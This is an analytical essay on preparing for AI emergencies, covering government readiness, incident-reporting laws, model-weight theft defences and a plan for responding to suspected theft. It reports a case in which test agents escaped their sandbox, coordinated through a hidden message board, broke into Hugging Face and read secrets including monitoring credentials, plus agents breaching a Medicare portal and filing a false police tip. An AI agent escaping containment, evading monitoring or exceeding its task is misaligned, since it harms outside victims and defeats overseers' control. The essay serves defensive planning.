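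The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because both would have repaired the critical systems. The research firm IDC put the cost of exaggerating the problem at $70 billion, about a quarter of the $300 billion total that The Conversation gives for preparing. I would not rely on either figure, and Quiggin complains with good reason that neither the Australian nor the US government compared costs with benefits.

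Waiting for a failure before acting is a poor policy for model weights, because the owner can't recover a stolen copy. It is sensible when someone can repair the damage the next morning, as with most payroll programs.

Quiggin's explanation for the spending also helps explain why institutions acted on the Y2K warning and not on others. Anyone who argued for waiting would have gained little by being right, and would have been blamed, and perhaps sued, if anything failed. Hardly anyone risked blame for spending too much. By 1997 most British audit firms had told clients that they could not approve their accounts without assurances about critical systems. The aid officials who delayed over Somalia had the opposite incentive. An institution that wants its staff to act on a warning should therefore make inaction at least as hard to defend as a false alarm. It also needs someone to question the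 spending, or it may overspend as institutions did on Y2K.

### Ordering the slow items first

Suppose a government expects a threat to arrive in 12 months and has no defence against it. Approval will take three months, design six, procurement nine and testing three. If each step waits for the one before, the defence will be ready after

3 + 6 + 9 + 3 = 21 months,

which is nine months late. The table compares this with three faster schedules.

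| Schedule | Months until ready | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 3 + 6 + 9 + 3 = 21 | 9 months late |
| Approval given before the warning | 6 + 9 + 3 = 18 | 6 months late |
| Design and procurement start together | 3 + 9 + 3 = 15 | 3 months late |
| Procurement starts at once, alongside approval and then design | 9 + 3 = 12 | Just in time |

Only the last schedule meets the deadline, and it has no margin for delay. It requires someone to order the items that take longest to get before the project has approval or a finished design, while the threat is still uncertain. That is possible only if the owner already has money to spend.

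Some of those orders will turn out to be mistakes. Suppose the slowest item costs $10 million and the supplier charges $2 million to cancel. Compared with the third schedule, ordering at once closes a three-month gap in protection. If the defence would prevent a $500 million loss, the early order is worthwhile when the chance of an attack during those three months is more than

$2 million ÷ $500 million = 0.4%.

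The order also has to suit the final design. General-purpose items, such as spare servers or a contract with an incident-response firm, are safer to buy early than custom equipment. If a wrong purchase forces the government to restart procurement at month nine, the defence will arrive at month 21, as late as in the slowest schedule.

The slow items for a developer probably include secure hardware and experienced security staff, while the slowest for a government is often a law. In October 2026, the industry insiders said they expected a major AI event within six to 12 months. A 21-month programme begun then would finish in July 2028.

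### What governments could do in an AI emergency

Governments have made more progress on rules than on the means to carry them out. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Sixteen had relatively stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, but only seven had such arrangements for resources and the capacity to implement policy. About 40% had them for responding to and learning from incidents, and seven had them for sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders. An assessment based on public documents will miss secret plans and may give credit for published plans that wouldn't work.

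In 2024 Wasil and colleagues examined how the US federal government would handle a loss of control over an AI system, the theft of model weights and the use of a model to develop biological weapons. Their ten recommendations included an AI emergency unit, scenario-specific plans with triggers, regular drills and a clearer division of responsibility among agencies.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 took up part of this work. It told CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to add AI to its instructions for responding to incidents, and called for a centre where organisations could share information about AI threats. But *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, found that many of the plan's initiatives still needed legal authority, detailed rules and money. CNAS wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, to lead on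 AI risks across agencies. It also called for contingency plans, joint exercises with companies and a way to review incidents afterwards. Much of this repeats the 2024 list, which suggests that the government had put little of it in place by then. The voluntary accord that companies signed with the White House in September 2026 can't supply the missing legal authority.

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). This places AI within a system that already assigns responsibilities and mobilises resources for other disasters. In September 2025, a standards body issued separate guidelines that sort AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

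Chinese regulators have also shown that they can act quickly. In early 2026, they restricted the use of the AI agent OpenClaw in state-owned enterprises and government agencies after it spread through technology companies and local governments. This was a limited test because the state was mostly giving orders to its own organisations, and the software had not caused a catastrophe. Zhang and colleagues consider China's preparations for catastrophic risk underdeveloped because most existing measures deal with harmful content and ordinary security. They want regulators to require tests for dangerous capabilities and a frontier safety framework from each leading developer. By their own account, these requirements are closer to prevention than to emergency response.

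The European Union's AI Act comes closest to giving a government body legal power over the models themselves. It allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine a provider that doesn't comply. However, this is a regulatory procedure, and an agent could keep moving between computers before it is complete.

Britain's AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 frontier systems by December 2025, so ministers have better technical advice than most, but testing doesn't settle who may order a shutdown. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warned in 2024 that the country had no proper system for reporting AI incidents, so the responsible department lacked up-to-date information about them.

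The Australian government's National AI Plan of December 2025 assigns AI incidents to the existing crisis framework. Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors argue in Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* that officials would probably treat such an incident as a cyberattack, for lack of a better category. The framework defines a cyber incident as one that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. A model that teaches someone to make a biological weapon does none of these things, so the wrong minister might lead the response, advised by the wrong experts.

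Their argument is strongest for misuse of that kind and for some control incidents. The theft of model weights is plainly a breach of confidentiality, and an AI-assisted attack on a bank would also fit the cyber plan. But that plan may not include the developers and data-centre operators who could restrict or switch off a model. Grundy and Sadler want the government to meet these developers and operators in advance and settle who can authorise what. They also want it to review whether its infrastructure security law adequately covers companies that supply computing power for AI.

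### Why a duty to report is not a power to respond

Several governments require developers to report serious incidents to them, or soon will. The main rules set different reporting deadlines.

| Rule | Status | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 72 hours |
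| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; five days for serious cybersecurity breaches; other deadlines for other harms |

A report gives officials information, but not the right to enter a data centre, the staff to understand what they find there, or the power to order a shutdown. Under SB 53, a company that breaks the rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek (McGuireWoods, 2025). The penalty punishes a failure to comply but does not stop an incident. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it is unclear what will happen after a company files a report.

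The deadlines are also better suited to learning from incidents than to stopping them. A security officer may have only a few minutes to interrupt a theft, far less than the fifteen days allowed for a report. Even learning will be slow in California, because the reports are exempt from public-records requests and the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish only an annual summary without company names. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027. Other developers may therefore wait a year to hear of a weakness they share.

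In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal test and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The reporting requirement covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and KQED adds that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

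The exclusion is narrower than that description suggests. It is part of a provision on models that deceive their developer to defeat its controls, and it covers only evaluations designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, so a regulator might have disputed whether the exclusion applied. The requirement for injury or catastrophe leaves a larger gap, because a thief could copy a company's model weights without triggering a report as long as nobody had yet been harmed.

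SB 53 still required OpenAI to publish and follow a frontier safety framework. OpenAI also had to send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, normally every three months, as *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* describes. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). California therefore required OpenAI to plan for such an escape, but not to report this one. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about the incident.

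New York's law may leave the same gap, since Zhang and colleagues describe its text as nearly identical to California's. A better rule would cover near misses and any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, even if no one was hurt. It would also require that other developers receive an anonymised alert within days.

Even if the reporting gap were closed, someone would still need the authority to act. A law granting that authority would specify which official can order a developer or cloud provider to suspend a model, what evidence the official needs, how long the order lasts before a court or legislature must review it, and who pays if the order was a mistake. Without these limits, an official who fears blame for a disaster might shut down models too readily, much as managers overspent on Y2K. An order that expired after 72 hours unless a judge renewed it would give engineers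 time to investigate while limiting the damage from a false alarm.

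## Preparing for the theft of model weights

An emergency order can suspend a model for 72 hours, but it can't undo the copying of its weights. Most defences against weight theft therefore have to be in place before an attempt, and the rest have to work within hours.

### What each security level withstands

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the standard reference, identified 38 distinct ways to steal a model. Some are digital, some are physical, and some depend on people inside the company.

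A defender has to deal with all 38 attack routes. If each defence holds 99% of the time and failures are independent, an attacker who tries every route would still succeed about 32% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.32).

RAND also set out five security levels, each meant to withstand a stronger class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of their operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, $1,000 |
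| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies on a routine operation | 100 people with varied skills, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

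A state that badly wants a model can spend 1,000 times as much as the attackers that level 3 is meant to stop. Even a company at level 5 could expect to defeat most, but not all, top-priority operations.

### A warning that developers accepted

In June 2024, The Washington Times (2024) reported a similar warning from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies. After meeting insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies, its researchers concluded that some top laboratories were poorly protected against spies.

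Developers largely agreed. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the evaluation organisation METR compared companies' policies and found model weight security in 11 of them and capability thresholds in only nine. Companies have also spent money on the problem by recruiting former intelligence staff, with OpenAI reportedly hiring from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

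Governments have accepted the warning too, at least formally. California's SB 53, for example, requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, accepts the warning most clearly. It recommends security roughly in line with RAND's level 4 for models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate the work of top research teams. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it if other developers don't.

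### The December 2026 reviews

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the ratings to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said on the record that neither was "even fully" at level 3.

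Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the reviews, saying that RAND had done them without access to the company's internal systems. This is a fair reason to doubt a precise rating, but an outside reviewer can miss weaknesses as easily as defences. Faisal does not report a reply from OpenAI. Neither company immediately responded to Reuters, which could not verify the report.

The best evidence about Anthropic is its own risk report of August 2026, which puts two groups outside the scope of the company's protections: sophisticated insiders, and states using chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could yet stop them. A company has little reason to invent such a weakness, so this admission is stronger evidence than an anonymous rating. RAND's level 3 covers insiders, so a company that doesn't protect against sophisticated ones could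 well be rated just below it.

The evidence about OpenAI is thinner. CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI in September 2026 with help from Anthropic's Claude. A break-in at the company doesn't show that its weights could be stolen, so it can't confirm a rating, but it makes it harder to believe that OpenAI could keep out a state.

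No public evidence suggests that either company has reached level 4, and that question matters more than whether either is slightly above or below level 3.

### Why the gap persists

Higher security slows research. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) lists what Rosen thinks the companies would have to do: cut systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can reach. All of these measures would affect researchers' daily work. If 1,000 researchers each lost half an hour of an eight-hour day to access requests and isolated machines, the company would lose the work of about 60 people.

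The time needed to build defences is another obstacle. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former member of Anthropic's security team says the problem can probably be solved but will take some work. If level 5 took five years to build, a programme begun in December 2026 would finish in December 2031, too late to protect any model trained before then.

Developers can shorten the wait by starting before a model needs the protection, as Anthropic did with the safeguards described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). *AI companies aren't planning to secure* points out that a company that starts late may train a dangerous model on schedule and find that the security it needs doesn't exist.

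Money and time may not be enough to reach the highest level of security. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that RAND judged protection against the most capable states "currently not possible" and said it would need help from the national security community. Rosen wants the US government to give companies classified threat assessments and specialist help. Companies can't buy either, and employees usually need security clearances to read the assessments.

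A theft may also cost the developer less than one might expect. A thief who sold access to a stolen model would take customers from the developer, but a foreign intelligence service would probably run the model in secret and take hardly any.

The problem is also getting harder. A commentary on the August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), gives the company's reasons. Developers keep adding computing capacity from suppliers whose security varies, which gives intruders more places to try. Better models help attackers faster than defenders can improve. And as companies close other ways of getting at a model's abilities, stealing the weights becomes more attractive. A developer that completes a two-year security programme may only have kept pace with the threat.

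### Is stronger security worth the delay?

Supporters of much stronger security argue that a lead in AI is worth little if a rival can copy it. The essay *Lock Down the Labs*, from Situational Awareness, argues that all the money and effort that go into building advanced AI are wasted if China can steal the result. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the laboratories could do far more and that the government should require them to.

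A made-up example shows when a company would gain from the delay. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its rivals, and that better security would use up two of those months. A theft would wipe out the lead. With the better security, the chance of theft is 10%, so the developer keeps on average

0.9 × 4 = 3.6 months.

Without it, the chance of theft is *q*, and the developer keeps (1 − *q*) × 6 months. The delay pays if

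(1 − *q*) × 6 < 3.6, or *q* > 40%.

This counts only the developer's own lead. The harm the thief would do to other people is a reason to accept the delay at a lower *q*. Much of the disagreement is about *q*, which is hard to settle because a state that steals a model has good reason to hide the theft.

The main argument against the delay is that it would also slow useful work. *Implications of the AI security gap* warns that security good enough to stop states would greatly slow safety research along with everything else. Such security would also leave some dangers in place, since an intruder could cause a catastrophe by sabotaging a model without stealing anything. Anthropic also argues that if careful developers stopped to improve their security and others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

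*Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* raises a less familiar objection, that better security might make countries race harder because winning is worth more when the winner's model is harder to steal. The essay presents this only as a possibility, and it seems a weak reason to leave weights exposed, since companies are already racing with the security they have.

The objections are strongest against level 5 and against one company acting alone. They are much weaker against measures that barely slow down work, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights or requiring two people to approve access. These measures won't stop a determined state, but they can make theft slower and more expensive, which keeps out weaker attackers and gives the company time to notice. For level 4, Anthropic's argument lends support to a rule that binds every frontier developer, because a company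 that paused to comply would then lose little ground to its rivals.

### What a limit on outgoing data buys

A company can gain time cheaply by limiting how fast data may leave the systems that hold its weights. The figures below are illustrative, since developers don't publish the size of their models' files or their limits. For a file of *S* bytes and a limit of *r* bits per second, the time a copy takes to leave is

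*T* = 8 × *S* ÷ *r*.

A two-terabyte file takes about 4.4 hours to transfer at one gigabit per second and about 18.5 days at ten megabits per second.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time for two terabytes to leave | Share gone after 90 minutes | Share gone after a 60-hour weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 34% | All |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 3.4% | All |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 0.3% | 13.5% |

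Suppose a company takes 60 minutes to notice a transfer, 180 to verify that nobody approved it, 15 to decide what to do and 30 to cut the connection, for a total of 285 minutes. At one gigabit per second, the copy is complete after 267 minutes, so the company acts 18 minutes too late. At ten megabits per second, the thief has copied only about 1% of the file when the company cuts the connection.

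The limit also makes false alarms less costly by giving engineers time to investigate. In the earlier example, a single alert meant only a 4% chance of theft, far too low to justify a $100 million shutdown. Executives with only a few hours to decide would have to guess, but if copying the file takes 18 days, engineers can spend a working day checking whether the alert has an innocent cause while a thief gets less than 2% of the file.

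These measures only help if someone is monitoring for theft. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors at its data-labelling vendors had obtained a key to models they weren't supposed to use. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the contractors' route had been open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody took weights, but if someone had been copying them out at ten megabits per second for the two weeks in which one of the most capable models was exposed, they would have had about three-quarters of the file before the tip arrived.

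A limit is harder to apply in practice than in the arithmetic, because a developer has to send data out to serve its customers. Suppose a million people are using a model at once, and each receives 50 tokens (short pieces of text) per second at about four bytes each. Sending the answers alone takes 1.6 gigabits per second, so a company-wide limit of ten megabits per second would shut down the developer's business.

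The company therefore needs a strict limit on how fast the machines that store the weights can send data, and a separate check on the traffic that carries answers to customers. The limit has to apply to the machines' combined traffic, because 100 machines sending ten megabits per second each can send a gigabit per second together. Engineers also need an exception to the limit so that they can move a new model to another data centre in less than 18 days. That exception is the most sensitive part of the arrangement, and two people should have to approve each use of it.

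File size also affects how long a theft takes. Many developers keep smaller versions of a model that are cheaper to run, and a thief could copy out a half-terabyte version in under five days at the lowest limit in the table. Network limits also don't prevent someone from carrying the weights out of the building on a storage device.

Anthropic lists limits on outgoing data and two-person approval among ten controls that protect its weights. But according to the commentary on its August report, Anthropic removed caveats about six of the ten from the public version without identifying which six. Outsiders can therefore see that the controls exist but not how long they would delay a theft.

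### Copying a model without stealing it

A rival can also copy much of what a model does without obtaining its weights, by training its own model on the first model's answers. This is called distillation. Anthropic uses the term "distillation attack" when someone does this systematically and without permission, by getting around controls such as regional bans. In its September *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), Anthropic accused seven laboratories based in China of such attacks since February. CyberScoop names Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Xiaomi and Zhipu among them.

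Weight theft and distillation call for different preparations, though news reports can easily blur them. Someone who steals weights has to reach a protected file, and then has the model itself. Distilling a model only requires opening accounts and asking a great many questions, but it produces an imitation that is better at some tasks than at others.

A limit on outgoing data does not protect against distillation. Anthropic counts an attack as successful if it collects at least roughly 10,000 transcripts and they bring a real improvement in high-risk abilities. If each transcript were 20 kilobytes, an attacker could download them all in under three minutes even at ten megabits per second. Developers can instead check who customers are, look for patterns across many accounts and hide some of the model's reasoning. Anthropic rewrites some of the text its models produce between steps, which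 clearly reduced what a copycat model learned about coding and hacking. The results for biology were mixed, and the company does not yet consider these defences highly robust.

An incident team should decide early whether it is facing theft or distillation. If it mistakes distillation for theft, it may needlessly take the weight store offline and halt its own researchers' work. If it makes the opposite mistake, it will close some customer accounts while the weights are still being copied out.

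### A plan for suspected theft

The table sets out a developer's contingency plan in the order people would have to make the decisions. The roles are again only suggestions.

| Stage | Decision | Who takes it | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected theft | Whether to restrict access to the weights | Security officer on duty | Written permission to act alone; logs that an intruder can't erase |
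| Verification | Whether anyone approved the transfer, and how much has left | Incident lead, with storage and network engineers | A list of approved transfers; separate counts of data read and data sent |
| Containment | Whether to cut outgoing connections or take the weight store offline | Either of two named executives, or the officer if neither decides within 15 minutes | A cut-off that staff have tried; contracts that allow a sudden suspension |
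| Notifying government | Whether to call before the facts are certain | Head of security | A named official and a deputy; a telephone line outside the company's network; a draft message |
| Assessing the thief's new abilities | What someone could do with this model, and how soon | Head of model testing, with government experts | Results from tests without safeguards; an estimate of the hardware needed to run the model |
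| Warning likely targets | Whom to warn, and what to ask them to do | Lead government official, advised by the developer | Contacts for each kind of target; draft instructions |
| Longer-term defence | What to rebuild, and whether the next model can go ahead | The board | Reserve money; an outside investigator under contract; a written condition for resuming |

The logs need particular care, because without them the team can't verify anything. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran its vendors' traffic without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. The setting that switched off the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have caught, so nobody noticed for eleven months. Staff later had to search stored conversations for signs of misuse, and found nothing worrying. A company should keep the record of a control separate from the control, so that a single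 mistake or intruder can't disable both.

Verification needs a deadline because engineers can nearly always think of one more innocent explanation to check. A sensible rule is to treat a transfer as theft if nobody has explained it within a set period. With the ten-megabit limit, that period could be eight hours. Without a limit, the copy would be complete within about four hours, so a company with fast connections should contain the transfer first and verify afterwards.

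Containment is worthwhile even after a thief has copied much of the file, because part of a set of weights will not normally run as the original model. The thief may therefore come back for the rest, so the team should replace passwords and access keys as well as cut the connection. It should also stop discussing the incident on the company's ordinary email and chat, which the intruder may be reading.

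It is a mistake to wait for certainty before telling the government about a suspected theft, though lawyers will probably advise it. The law may allow waiting, since reporting rules such as California's don't cover a theft until it has hurt someone. But intelligence agencies may already know that a foreign service has the files, which would settle the question faster than a week of studying logs, and a false alarm would only slightly embarrass the company. The first message can be short, covering what the company has seen, what it doesn't yet know, and when it will call again.

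To assess what a thief could do with stolen weights, the developer can test its own exact copy of the model. The test has to use the model without its safeguards. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, have identical weights, and the main difference is that Fable 5, the public model, has broader filters around it. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5, the restricted model, so a team that tested only the public product would badly underestimate the danger.

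The team should also compare the stolen model with models anyone can already download. According to the commentary, the freely available GLM 5.3 is as capable as Mythos 5. If so, stealing Mythos 5 would give a hacker little new capability, and an alarming warning to every bank in the country would be hard to justify.

The list of what a thief may have taken along with the weights should include research documents and code. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that unpublished discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. A thief who found notes on those discoveries could use the discoveries without running any model.

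A warning to likely targets should include instructions. A hospital that hears only that "a powerful AI model may be in hostile hands" will be no better prepared than before. The instructions should depend on the assessment. If the model is good at finding flaws in software, operators should install overdue updates and disconnect systems they can't update. If it is strong in biology, the warning should go to companies that make DNA to order, so they can check their customers more carefully.

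Officials may want to keep the theft secret so that the thief doesn't learn they have discovered it. This can be justified, but it also leaves those who could be attacked using the model exposed. A compromise would be to warn the operators of critical services privately within, say, 72 hours, unless a named minister decides otherwise and records why.

If investigators haven't found out how the thief took the weights, the next model will be as easy to steal as the last one, and it will be more capable. Before any theft happens, the board should write down what it would need to know about one before training or releasing the next model, because executives who set that condition after a theft will do so with a launch date in mind.

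### When the copy has already gone

Once a thief has a complete copy of the weights, no shutdown, law or payment will reliably remove it, and the thief can pass it on. This is the obvious objection to much of this plan, and it is why prevention deserves most of the money. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) criticises Anthropic on these grounds for leaving state attackers out of scope while holding a model whose theft would be extremely bad.

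Responding after a theft can still reduce the harm, because the thief must first find suitable computers and people who can set the model up, and plan how to use it. Suppose the thief needs 30 days to do this, and the most exposed organisations need 20 days to repair their systems. If the developer and the government warn those organisations two days after the theft, they finish the repairs on day 22, eight days before the thief is ready. If the developer waits 15 days to warn them, they finish on day 35, five days after the thief is ready.

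Defenders can also use the same model. In 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure important software first. After a theft, a developer could likewise give selected organisations access to the stolen model and help them find flaws before the thief does. The developer would need agreements and working accounts in place before the theft, because 30 days is little time to negotiate with a few dozen hospitals and power companies.

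Governments can make a stolen model harder to run. If the thief is a criminal group that has to rent computers, cloud companies can watch for customers trying to run the model and refuse them service. Investigators may identify the thief, which allows prosecution or sanctions and may discourage later attempts. A stolen model also becomes outdated as its owner improves the original. If the owner has closed the route the thief used, the thief has to break in again to get those improvements.

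These measures work best against attackers that level 3 should already stop. A major state may have its own computers and specialists ready, and could be running the model within days, before most targets had read the warning. It might also use the model for espionage, leaving victims with nothing obvious to report. A fast response to such a theft would mainly protect the next model and the organisations that could act within the first few days.

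## Preparing for AI agents that act without authorisation

When someone steals model weights, the developer is the first victim and has a strong incentive to find the intruder. In a control incident, the intruder is the developer's own agent, and the victim may be an organisation that has never dealt with the developer. The early signs are easy to miss because they are mixed in with work that someone asked the agent to do.

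In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, without being told to. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, and were looking for the answers. Both companies published accounts, so outsiders can compare what each company knew with what it did. Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI released on 26 August. OpenAI has an obvious interest in how the incident is described, but the security firm CrowdStrike helped to validate the key findings, and the report's most useful passages are admissions by OpenAI.

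| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff let the run continue |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal server, and take it offline |
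| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, run code on 41 of its servers and copy four private code repositories |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which has detected and contained the intrusion, discloses it without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network starts a new investigation |
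| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI recognises that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down the last known copy from the family of models mainly responsible |

### Three signs that changed little

Only the signs of late May, 27 June and 5 July were warnings, because people saw them and could have acted. Investigators later found older traces, including a file that an agent had left on the server on 20 April, but nobody noticed those at the time.

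The decision on 27 June to let the run continue is the most instructive. The responders knew that agents were leaving each other messages on an internal server and using it to move around the network, but they had no rule for how to respond. The agents were attacking OpenAI's own server, which was not part of the test, though the decision is understandable because hacking is expected during a hacking test. A rule to pause any run that touches a system outside its task would have required them to pause this one, without anyone having to judge how worrying it was.

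A pause would have taken little time. Suppose it means losing three days of testing, while an escape leads to 60 days of stopped work and repairs. By the cost-loss rule, pausing to fix the problem is worthwhile if it prevents an escape more than 5% of the time. The 60-day figure is invented, but OpenAI did lose a good deal of time. It disabled ExploitGym, delayed its largest training runs and, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, put off releasing its next model, Astra.

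Pausing the tests would not have been enough without a good reason to restart them. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI's responders closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt the server. Tests resumed the next day, and by 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling the repair did not know about the message board or grasp why it mattered, although another team had seen it about six weeks before. They treated the problem as a faulty server, but part of the problem was that a group of agents kept looking for a way out.

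OpenAI could hardly have found every unknown flaw in the server before restarting, but it could have kept the hacking tests off and blocked all outbound connections from its other research workloads, as it did at first on 20 July. These restrictions slow research, and on 7 July they may have seemed excessive to people who knew only some of the facts.

The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at a weekend, including the Independence Day weekend. The break-in at Hugging Face also began on a Saturday. Four dates are weak evidence of a pattern, but agents can keep running through weekends, when responders are off work. Hugging Face's repairs included alerts that reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

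### Hugging Face investigates without commercial models

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes how the company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. Investigators then also used AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. This required submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and did not send any of the stolen passwords in the logs outside the company.

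Hugging Face advises having a capable model vetted and ready before an incident. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, suggests that companies ask whether they could switch to a model they control, without going through procurement, if their provider refused to process their files during an incident. Alternatively, a company can have a provider approve its investigators for fuller access. OpenAI put Hugging Face into such a programme after the intrusion. Enrolling beforehand costs little, but it leaves the victim dependent on a provider whose own agents may be the attackers, so a company should prepare both options if it can afford to.

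### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence about the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only "in its capacity as a Hugging Face customer". The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own network, and at first nothing connected it to Hugging Face. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation.

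OpenAI's response time was more than four times as long as the attack. The agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July (all times UTC) and were copying its source code by 00:54 on 13 July, about 44 hours later. The alert that led OpenAI to the truth came at 12:03 on 19 July, more than eight days after the first extraction.

OpenAI's responders took another five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. During that time, the agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. OpenAI took even longer to find every copy of the model. It reported that the model family was shut down by 23 July, then discovered a remaining, little-used version, which it stopped on 29 July.

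OpenAI (2026) took responsibility in a public statement a day after the recognition. It outlined the intrusion but left out the signs from May and June. Three days later, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), the company promised a technical report without giving a date. The report came out 36 days after the first statement. Publishing a short statement early and a full report later is sensible, since first accounts need correcting. But if the first statement had mentioned that agents were leaving messages for one another, other developers would have known what to look for in their own logs. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

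### Two slower notifications

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Fortune reported in October that an Anthropic model had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders in July, and that Anthropic did not find out for about two months.

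A notification delay has two parts, the time the developer takes to discover the incident and the time it then takes to tell the victim. In the Hugging Face case, discovery took nine days and notification less than one. Discovery also accounts for most of the delay in the police tip case. The Medicare delay was roughly three months in total, but the available dates don't separate the two parts. OpenAI needed better monitoring if it learned of the breach only in September, but if it knew in July, it needed someone with the authority and the duty to notify the Australian government.

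Hugging Face was also an unusually capable victim. It found the intruder itself, published what it knew and could check OpenAI's evidence against its own. A police department that often receives odd messages through its web form has no reason to suspect that another one came from an AI agent, and no way of knowing which company to contact. The harder an incident is for the victim to detect, the more the victim depends on the developer to notice it.

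### What the federal practices would have changed

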